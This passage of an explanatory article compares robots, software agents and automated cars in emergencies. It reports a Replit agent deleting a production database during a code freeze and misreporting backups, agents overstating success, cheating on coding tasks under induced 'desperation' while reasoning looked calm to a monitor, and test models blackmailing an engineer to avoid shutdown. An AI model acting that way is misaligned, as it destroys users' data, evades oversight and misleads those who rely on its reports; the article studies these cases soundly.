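3. Each recorded action gets a positive label if it did enough better than that network expected, and a negative label otherwise. Operators' corrections always count as positive.
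4. The policy trains on all the data with these labels. When it runs, it receives the positive label as an input.

The method keeps slow and clumsy attempts in the training data but labels them so the policy can avoid repeating them. The chess model that received a comfortable clock reading worked similarly. A newer model, π0.7, extends the idea by labelling the speed and quality of each demonstration, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

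Learning from attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The baseline had already had some offline reinforcement learning and then copied demonstrations of the task. In a separate test, successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts with no human corrections. Amin and colleagues also used the method to stop the robot from folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

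They found operators' corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but not for making the robot faster. An operator who takes over disrupts the task, and even experts do not correct the robot consistently.

*RL Token* describes a quicker method for the hardest few seconds of a task. Xu and colleagues froze the large model and trained a small network to edit the movements it proposed. The small network learned to

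maximise (expected reward) − β × (squared distance from the proposed movement)

where β sets how closely it must follow the original policy. With between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data per task, this made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. For driving in a small screw, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The median time to plug in the Ethernet cable fell to 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, and half of the attempts were faster than any human demonstration. When the plug did not go in at once, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly, which no operator had done in the demonstrations.

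The reward for π∗0.6 penalises a second spent fumbling and a second spent checking that the way is clear equally. Training for speed with these rewards could therefore remove useful caution along with hesitation, and neither study tested for this.

### Reactions set by force limits

Designers often write a rule for how a robot reacts to unexpected contact. The robot compares the torque its motors should need for a movement with the torque it measures. If the difference passes a threshold, something is probably pushing against it, and the robot either stops or yields, which means going slack or backing away. Stopping prevents a harder impact but can leave a hand trapped. Yielding frees the hand, but an arm that goes slack may drop what it is holding.

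Engineers call the wider approach power and force limiting. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says robots using it usually work without safety fences, so they can touch people. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on the force and pressure of such contact. The 2025 standard for industrial robots now includes that specification.

A force limit also restricts how fast a robot may move before it touches anyone. Suppose an arm with effective mass *m* hits a part of the body that behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*. If all the arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring, then ½*mv*² = *F*² ÷ 2*k*, which gives

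peak force *F* = *v* × √(*mk*)

If, for illustration, *m* is 4 kg, *k* is 40,000 newtons per metre and the limit is 200 newtons, the arm may move at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At that speed it reaches the limit after pressing in by 5 millimetres, which takes about 10 milliseconds if the motors keep pushing. With the 130-millisecond delay of the ankles in the balance experiment, the motors would drive the arm towards a depth of 6.5 centimetres before the robot reacted, too late to keep the force within the limit.

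The threshold cannot be too low either, because many tasks require force. The robot that learned to press and wiggle a plug has to push against the socket, and a simple threshold does not distinguish a socket from a finger. The part of the industrial standard that covers the robots themselves, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, where this matters too.

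### Ordinary errors and real emergencies

No study here compares all three training methods on one task, but two comparisons come close. On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues trained one policy to imitate operators' corrections. It succeeded about as often as the policy trained by reward, but remained limited to human speed. Amin and colleagues used their T-shirt data to test a method that clones recorded actions in proportion to how well they turned out, much like the last step of implicit Q-learning. The resulting policy succeeded reasonably often but was much slower than π∗0.6.

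Imitation still contributed much to performance. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the original policy, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the method. Neither system learned purely offline, since the robots kept making new attempts during training. For falls, a purely offline method would need recordings of many robots falling in different ways, and each fall could damage the robot, which favours using an explicit objective and a simulator.

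The errors in the manipulation studies were ordinary, such as spilled coffee or a plug that missed its port. The robot could often try again, and nobody measured how it reacted when a cup started to fall or a hand suddenly got in the way. The fall studies staged emergencies, but Meng and colleagues say their system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, while falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. Neither fall policy's reward includes a penalty for hitting a person, so a robot that twists to protect its head could land on someone nearby.

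## Software agents: haste, overconfidence and destructive actions

Unlike a falling robot, which has about half a second to act, a software agent can usually investigate first, but some agents act hastily anyway.

For a software agent, an emergency is an outage, a failing task or a deadline that it could respond to with an irreversible action. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it with reasonable effort, such as deleting a file that has no backup. The agent whose database is filling up at night could permanently destroy something only by deleting records.

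The comparison with driving holds only in part. A driver facing an oncoming car can't pause, but most computer systems stay as they are until someone changes them, so doing nothing is often an agent's safest option. The urgency also often exists only in the text the agent reads. A message such as "must be fixed by nine" puts pressure on an employee who could lose their job, but it probably affects an agent mainly because hurried actions tend to follow such messages in human writing. Similarly, the chess model blundered less when researchers gave it a comfortable clock reading, even though the real clock had not changed.

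Some software emergencies are real, because a shop's website loses sales for every minute it is down. Suppose an agent can delete some records now or first spend ten minutes on a check that would reveal any mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the deletion is right, *b* the benefit of acting ten minutes sooner, and *L* the loss if the deletion is wrong. Acting now is better on average if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *b*)

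If ten minutes of downtime cost $100 and the records are worth $100,000, the agent should skip the check only if it is more than 99.9% sure. In the two-second driving case, waiting can do about as much harm as choosing wrongly. *L* and *b* are then roughly equal, and the threshold drops to about 50%.

### "Panic" in a game that waits

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that behaved as if it were short of time when it wasn't. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Pokémon Blue, a game in which the player trains creatures and has them fight. The model received a screenshot and text about the state of the game, and its output became button presses.

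When its creatures in Pokémon Blue were close to fainting, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape. Its reasoning also got noticeably worse, and for whole stretches of play it stopped using a route-finding tool that it used at other times. This happened often enough for people watching the live stream to notice. Google's report calls it simulated "panic", but the game's battles are turn-based, so taking longer to think would not have put the creatures in more danger.

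The report gives no measurements, only the observation that the two tended to happen together. Creatures are also more likely to be weak in the hard parts of the game, where the model might have reasoned badly anyway.

The agent's memory may have made the problem worse. It kept summaries of its play and a list of goals, which went back into the model as input. A false statement in them could mislead the model for a long time. The agent spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in a later remake of the game. Sometimes it deliberately let all its creatures faint, which sends the player back to a healing centre but costs half their money, instead of trying to walk out. A repeated note that the team must escape at once could persist in the same way.

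The same model could also be patient. On one road, it got stuck on a square it could not walk off, because Zhang's set-up pressed the buttons too slowly. It tried different things for four hours, then escaped by flying to another town. Ordinary players never face this trap, so the model can't have learned the solution from anyone's account of it.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit, a coding platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change anything. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. LatestLY reproduces posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

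The agent's statements after the deletion are less reliable. It told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version because it had destroyed them all, but he restored the data anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up this answer or did not know what recovery options it had. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the database, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

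That answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, though many people have taken it as an explanation. A language model can produce it just by continuing the conversation in a likely way, since people often write "I panicked" after such a mistake. The agent had also just been wrong about the backup, which Lemkin could check, and we have even less reason to trust its account of an internal state that he could not check.

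The false claim about the backup could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost the data unnecessarily.

### Changing the pressure inside a model

Researchers can test whether something like panic affects a model by changing the model's internal state directly. In a test published in 2026, Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside one of the company's Claude models that correspond to emotion concepts, including desperation and calm. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked, without changing its instructions.

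Strengthening the internal pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, while strengthening the pattern for calm made cheating less likely. Because the researchers changed only the internal pattern, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Pokémon observations, though it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

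In some cases, the model cheated more but its written reasoning still looked calm. A monitor that looks for panicky language would miss those cases, and might also wrongly flag an agent that sounds worried but acts sensibly.

### Confident before, during and after

An agent that overestimates its chance of success will also take risks it shouldn't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages.

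| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate three quarters of the way through | Average estimate for the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

The agent's confidence fell as it worked and rose again once it had a finished product to review. Its doubts along the way were about as strong on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a rule that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted good work about as often as bad.

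The final estimates were not much better. Under the standard review, 72% of the estimates for failed tasks were still 70% or higher. If a company let its agents make a risky change whenever they were at least 70% sure, the rule would, on these figures, let through almost three quarters of the failures.

Combining predictions from several models doesn't necessarily help either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed before any work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A majority vote would have kept the wrong predictions, as it would among drivers who share a bias.

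Kaddour and colleagues got better results by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs. The share of failed tasks that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a small code change an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and the change did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so the model became less confident but no better at telling them apart.

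An agent can also stay confident despite available evidence that it is wrong. In a test from *ResearchGym* (2026), which sets agents real problems in AI research, one agent wrote that its results "should improve substantially" when they were close to zero. It later described its system as being in a strong state, although the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It made these claims after changing the code or starting a job, before testing anything. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or too little training time, and kept their original approach.

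Some of this confidence probably comes from human text, since people rarely publish a solution with a note that it will probably fail. But developers' training choices must matter too. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured how often models guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that they didn't know. The rates differed widely between leading models. These models presumably learned from much the same human text, so the text can't explain most of the difference.

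Scoring during training is one likely cause. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), which is 75% when *k* is 3. This is the same formula as for the deletion, with a benefit of 1 and a loss of *k*. A model trained without a penalty for wrong answers has been trained to act as if mistakes had no consequences.

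### When nobody in a team checks the whole

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present. They called the cause diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in teams of AI agents.

In the main test, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to meet the 95% target would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing cases,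 which the instructions described as fatal, and going over budget.

In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but five points or less for the other two models.

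Greater capability did not always make the gap larger. In a second test, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis test. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explain the gap less well for the news recommender, where they consistently accounted for part of it in only one model.

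A statistical adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, but the experiments with different team structures support that explanation. Having the manager put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a safety document written by the manager brought the gain to 32 points. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. First-aid courses similarly teach people to point at one person and tell them to call an ambulance.

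Programs that score higher by catching more sepsis cases also cost more. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, but others might prefer a different one. They tested only Claude models, on tasks that involved no sudden crisis. In a real outage, a team in which each agent watches one service could easily miss a failure that affects several.

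This behaviour resembles that of human bystanders, but the agents may not have learned it from people. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. A team of obedient agents can therefore neglect the system as a whole, just as a car trained by self-play can learn to roll through stop signs without copying human drivers.

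### Blocking the action or asking first

The surest way to prevent an agent from taking a destructive action is to make that action impossible. After the deletion, Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on a development database can't delete a production one. Fortune reports that the company also improved its system for restoring data and developed a planning-only mode. The separation works whether the agent is confused, hasty or wrong. However, engineers can only block actions they anticipate, and an agent that has to repair a live database needs access to it.

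Where an agent does need that access, the system can ask a person to confirm each irreversible step. Uber's test car in Tempe also waited one second before acting on an alarm, which made the crash worse because the car kept moving. In most software, a delay does far less harm. But confirmation, like Uber's design, relies on a person paying attention, and someone who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

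The person also needs accurate information. If Lemkin's agent had asked for permission and said that a backup existed, Lemkin would have had no more reason to trust that statement than its later claim that the backups were gone. The system should therefore check for a backup itself. It should also use the type of action to decide when to ask for confirmation, because agents' confidence is a poor guide.

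An agent may also face an emergency when nobody is awake to answer, so designers have to choose a default action in advance, as they would for a car with two seconds left. For the database that fills up at night, adding storage is a good default because someone can remove the extra storage in the morning.

### Rules and reasons

Developers can also write rules about what an agent should do when it can't finish a task properly. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports on a 37-page draft code that Microsoft intends to use in developing its models from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This could help in an emergency, because an agent that accepts stopping as a result has less reason to try something drastic than one that treats failure as the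 worst possible outcome.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models will follow it. A written instruction may not be enough, since the Replit agent deleted the database during a code freeze.

Training a model on the reasons behind a rule may work better than giving it the rule alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them in fictional dilemmas. In each one, the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often the model took the unethical option. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.)

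| Extra training | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

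The first kind of training resembles behaviour cloning, because it shows the model good actions to copy. It helped surprisingly little, even though the examples were very similar to the test. Adding reasons helped much more. Training on the advice about other people's dilemmas worked as well as training on the largest set of examples, with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. This matters for emergencies because developers can't write an example for every one.

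Kutasov and colleagues think the model made the unethical choices because it had too little safety training for such situations and fell back on what it had learned from human writing, treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI character might. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

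If this explanation is right, some bad behaviour under pressure comes from copying human-written fiction about machines rather than records of how people act in a crisis. A dramatic message about a server failure could then affect an agent partly because it reads like the start of such a story.

These tests involved deliberate wrongdoing, but an agent can delete the wrong database without meaning harm. Similar training might teach an agent to check for a backup before deleting anything, because it would understand why the check matters. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this. A trained agent could still be wrong about whether a backup exists, so engineers would have good reason to deny it access to the production database.

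## How a departure from human behaviour is tested

An automated car that brakes earlier than any recorded driver may have avoided a crash or braked for nothing, and nobody can call the early braking an improvement without finding out which. The most developed tests for this come from driving, partly because regulators have to decide which cars to allow on the road.

### Why matching a recording can't show improvement

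The easiest test to run compares the path a policy plans with the recorded path of a human driver. A common score is the distance between the two positions after a few seconds, where shorter is better.

Suppose a recorded driver is travelling at 50 km/h when an oncoming car starts to drift across. The driver begins to brake 1.3 seconds later, at 8 metres per second squared. One policy brakes just as hard but starts after 0.3 seconds, and another never reacts. Two seconds after the drift began, the car that braked early is 9.6 metres behind the recorded driver's position, and the car that did nothing is 2 metres ahead of it. By this score, which is the distance from the recorded position, doing nothing is almost five times better than braking early.

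Open-loop tests count every difference from the recorded driver as an error, so a policy scores worse if it improves on a late reaction. For example, the version of ChauffeurNet trained only to imitate drivers drove much worse than the final version but scored better on this kind of test. Closed-loop tests are fairer, though those that replay recorded traffic can still penalise a car for slowing down before the human driver did.

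### Asking people to score the alternatives

In Waymo's 2025 end-to-end driving data set, described earlier, the standard is instead the score from 0 to 10 that experts gave each of three possible paths. A policy earns a path's score if its plan stays close to that path, and less the further away it is. If the experts gave 5 to a late stop and 9 to an early one, a policy that planned the early stop would earn about 9, even if the recorded driver had stopped late.

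Under rater scoring, a manoeuvre that departs from the recording can therefore score higher than the recorded one, as long as people approve of it when they have time to think. However, a manoeuvre unlike any of the three paths scores badly even if it would work better than all of them. A swerve that starts a tenth of a second after the drift begins could easily score badly for this reason. Experts can also share a bias, and they judge a path without seeing how other road users would have responded to it.

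Hindsight can distort these scores too, because an expert who knows that a pedestrian did step out will tend to prefer the earlier stop.

### Waymo's reference drivers

Testers can use a reference driver to check whether a competent person in the car's position would have avoided the collision. Waymo's best-known reference driver is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how NIEON determines when to respond and what to do.

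To estimate when a driver would respond, Waymo's researchers define what the driver would expect at first in each type of conflict, such as the car ahead carrying on at the same speed. They then mark when the first evidence against that expectation appears and when the evidence is complete. A statistical model, fitted to data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road, predicts a later response when the evidence takes longer to build up. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, traditional estimates of reaction time ignore urgency, so they are too long for sudden conflicts and too short for gradual ones.

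Once NIEON responds, its braking reaches 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulate braking combined with a swerve to each side, and discard any swerve that would take the vehicle off the road or into a fixed object such as a sign.

NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver because no real driver is always attentive. It is still not the best a person could do, since its response time is a single estimate for attentive drivers and some of them will react faster. Its braking is more demanding, because NIEON always brakes close to the limit of a normal road surface, whereas most drivers on NHTSA's dry test track never braked as hard as the car could.

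In 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that uses the active inference model described earlier. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how the driver's beliefs change as the conflict develops and which manoeuvre the driver then picks. ReD needs no human annotation, so testers could run it on thousands of scenarios. Waymo also says that ReD can model a driver who anticipates a risk and slows down before any conflict begins.

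A more realistic reference driver can set a lower standard. In the medium incursion described earlier, most of the human drivers crashed, and the research model crashed 82.3% of the time. An automated car that crashed in 70% of those conflicts would do better than the model and people, but few passengers would call it good enough. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can look for other conflicts where the standard is this low.

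### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON to test Waymo's system on reconstructions of real fatal crashes. They requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers left out crashes that didn't suit the test, such as those on roads where Waymo did not operate, and then simulated Waymo's system in place of one of the drivers.

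In 39 of these simulations, the system was the responder, the driver who had to react to someone else's surprising action. It prevented 20 of the collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. In another three, a vehicle hit it from behind and it could do nothing. The remaining 16 required hard braking or steering, and the researchers also ran NIEON in those.

| Result | Waymo's system | NIEON |
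|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| With pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| At intersections, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions prevented is two crashes, both at intersections where another driver turned left across the car's path. If Waymo's system and NIEON were equally likely to do better whenever their results differed, Waymo's system would do better in both conflicts a quarter of the time by luck. The injury estimates are stronger evidence. In all six conflicts where NIEON crashed, Waymo's system had a lower estimated risk of serious injury, which would happen by luck about one time in 64. But all six involved a left turn, so they may reflect the same advantage.

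That advantage was a faster response. In three of its six crashes, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact, whereas Waymo's system had started some evasive action in every one.

The simulations simplify real driving in ways that could affect the results. The researchers used a single reconstruction of each crash, although a small change in timing can turn a collision into a near miss. They also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a swerving car usually had nothing else to hit. However, they assumed pessimistic processing delays for Waymo's system, which should make it look slower than it usually is.

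All four researchers worked for Waymo, which also built the driving system, the reference driver and the simulator. The engineering body SAE International scheduled Scanlon and colleagues' paper for publication on 7 April 2026, but Waymo had announced the same figures in September 2022. The figures therefore describe software that was already several years old by the publication date.

The crashes in the study all began with human mistakes. In *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that an automated car should be at least as good as NIEON. But he added that it must also avoid mistakes that people rarely make, and a collection of human crashes contains few of those. A test based on such crashes would probably miss a failure like that of the Cruise car that pulled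 over with a pedestrian trapped under it.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also use reference drivers. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains, UN Regulation 157 separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver. The regulation offers two models of such a driver as guidance, and both can brake but not steer.

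One model detects another car once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, waits a fixed 1.15 seconds, and then brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The other model predicts where both vehicles are going and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and harder if a crash looks imminent.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first study to compare either model with people in real near-crashes. It used 38 near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings in which a slower vehicle had cut in front of the recorded driver. The researchers removed the driver's braking from each reconstruction and let each model take over.

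The fixed-delay model braked in 34 of the events. In 27 of those it braked later than the human driver had, and its median response was half a second later. It crashed in three events that the human drivers had survived. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. People respond faster when a conflict develops faster, but this model always waits 1.15 seconds.

The path-predicting model avoided every crash but often braked far too early. It braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds and a lead of more than two seconds in five events. It once braked for a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore.

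These errors affect what a regulator would demand of an automated car. A regulator who used the fixed-delay model as the standard could excuse a crash that ordinary drivers avoid. One who used the path-predicting model could blame a car for a crash that no careful person would have prevented, because the model had already slowed down for a harmless wobble several seconds earlier.

The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, because all 38 avoided a crash and the models could only match that or do worse. Olleja and colleagues think this matters little, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also believe the recorded drivers were average or slightly less careful than average. If so, a model of a careful driver should brake slightly earlier than they did, which makes the half-second delay harder to defend.

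### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left. It was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. In the opposite lane, five cars were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

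Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

We can estimate how much faster the car must have reacted than the modelled driver. Slowing from speed *v* to speed *u* at a constant deceleration *b* takes a distance of

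(*v*² − *u*²) ÷ 2*b*

If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the human driver needs 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The human driver therefore starts braking 2 metres closer to the girl. The machine's whole advantage is that it brakes about 0.26 seconds earlier, the time a car takes to cover 2 metres at 17 mph.

The same arithmetic can show what a lower speed would have done. The following figures are an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. Suppose the car took 0.3 seconds to start braking after the girl came into view, so the human driver would have taken 0.56 seconds. She must then have appeared about 5.4 metres ahead of the car. If she had appeared at that distance whatever the car's speed, the results would be:

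| Approach speed | With the machine's delay | With the human delay |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A driver with ordinary human reactions who approached at 12 mph would have stopped about 0.6 metres short. The driver would still have stopped in time even if the machine's delay is assumed to be only 0.1 seconds. The calculation assumes that braking reaches full force at once, and it leaves out that a slower car would have arrived later, when the girl might have been somewhere else.

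NIEON cannot take this into account because it starts from the tested car's speed. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulations, Waymo's system drives up to the conflict and NIEON takes over only for the emergency response, so the simulated human starts with any excess speed. In one simulation, Waymo's system had approached at the speed limit, slightly faster than the real driver, and as a result NIEON hit the turning vehicle with a higher risk of injury than in the original crash.

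The researchers acknowledge this and describe NIEON as a test of collision avoidance only. Waymo was less careful in its statement about Santa Monica, calling the lower impact speed a demonstration of the system's "material safety benefit". But the comparison gives both drivers the same speed, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

Koopman's main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) is that a child stepping out between cars during school drop-off is predictable, and that a careful and competent driver would slow down before any child was visible. Koopman also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human*, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Quick reactions are therefore not enough to make a driver safe.

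Koopman is right about the benchmark, but that does not establish whether this car drove as carefully as an attentive human would have. Koopman contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit until it sees a collision coming, but the NTSB later reported that this car was 8 mph below the limit. It may have slowed down because of the school, or it may still have been speeding up after the turn. Nobody has published how fast attentive drivers travel on that street at drop-off time. If most of them drive at 12 mph, the car was less careful than they are, however quickly it braked. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

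The investigators have to consider the car's approach as well as its braking. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation on 28 January, covers whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and what it did after the impact. When the NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March, it had not yet determined a probable cause. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

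### What fleet crash rates add

A fleet's crash rate depends on how its cars approach a risk as well as how they react to it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

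| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% (25–40%) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 119% (38–369%) |

The rate at which Waymo's cars are hit from behind is useful for judging departures from human behaviour, because other drivers should run into them more often if they often brake in surprising ways. The rate was 40% lower than for human-driven cars. The confidence interval just includes no difference, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

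Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, while people fail to report many of their crashes. To compare the two, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The human figures exclude motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, but the researchers could not match the two groups by speed limit or time of day.

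Some of the gap in injuries is unrelated to driving, because almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty and fewer people were at risk. The sample is also too small to show much about deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, but on very few miles.

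*Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation, cites two other analyses that support the same conclusion. Waymo's own research on 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Both cover many of the same miles as the institute's study, so they help check its method but add less new evidence than studies of separate fleets would. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless mileage was more than five times the distance that Teoh and colleagues examined.

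Even a perfect comparison of crash rates could not show that Waymo's cars have better emergency reactions than people. The cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but they could achieve that by leaving longer gaps rather than braking faster. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still be worse than an attentive person in a particular kind of emergency. Testing therefore needs both fleet statistics and simulated reference drivers. The statistics cover only Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

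### The careful and competent driver in law

British law sets a standard for automated vehicles above that of the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The government published a draft in June 2026. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft contains ten principles and that the consultation closed on 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

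A planned UN regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same words. Under its general standard, an automated system must be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". It would apply more widely than Regulation 157, which covers lane-keeping systems. When the UK consultation opened in June, the UN had not yet adopted the regulation, and the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

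*Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, commissioned by the UK Department for Transport (DfT), notes that nobody has precisely defined a careful and competent driver. Members of the public in the study found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and tended to describe such a driver by behaviour rather than crash rates. The draft principles also focus on behaviour, covering control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions.

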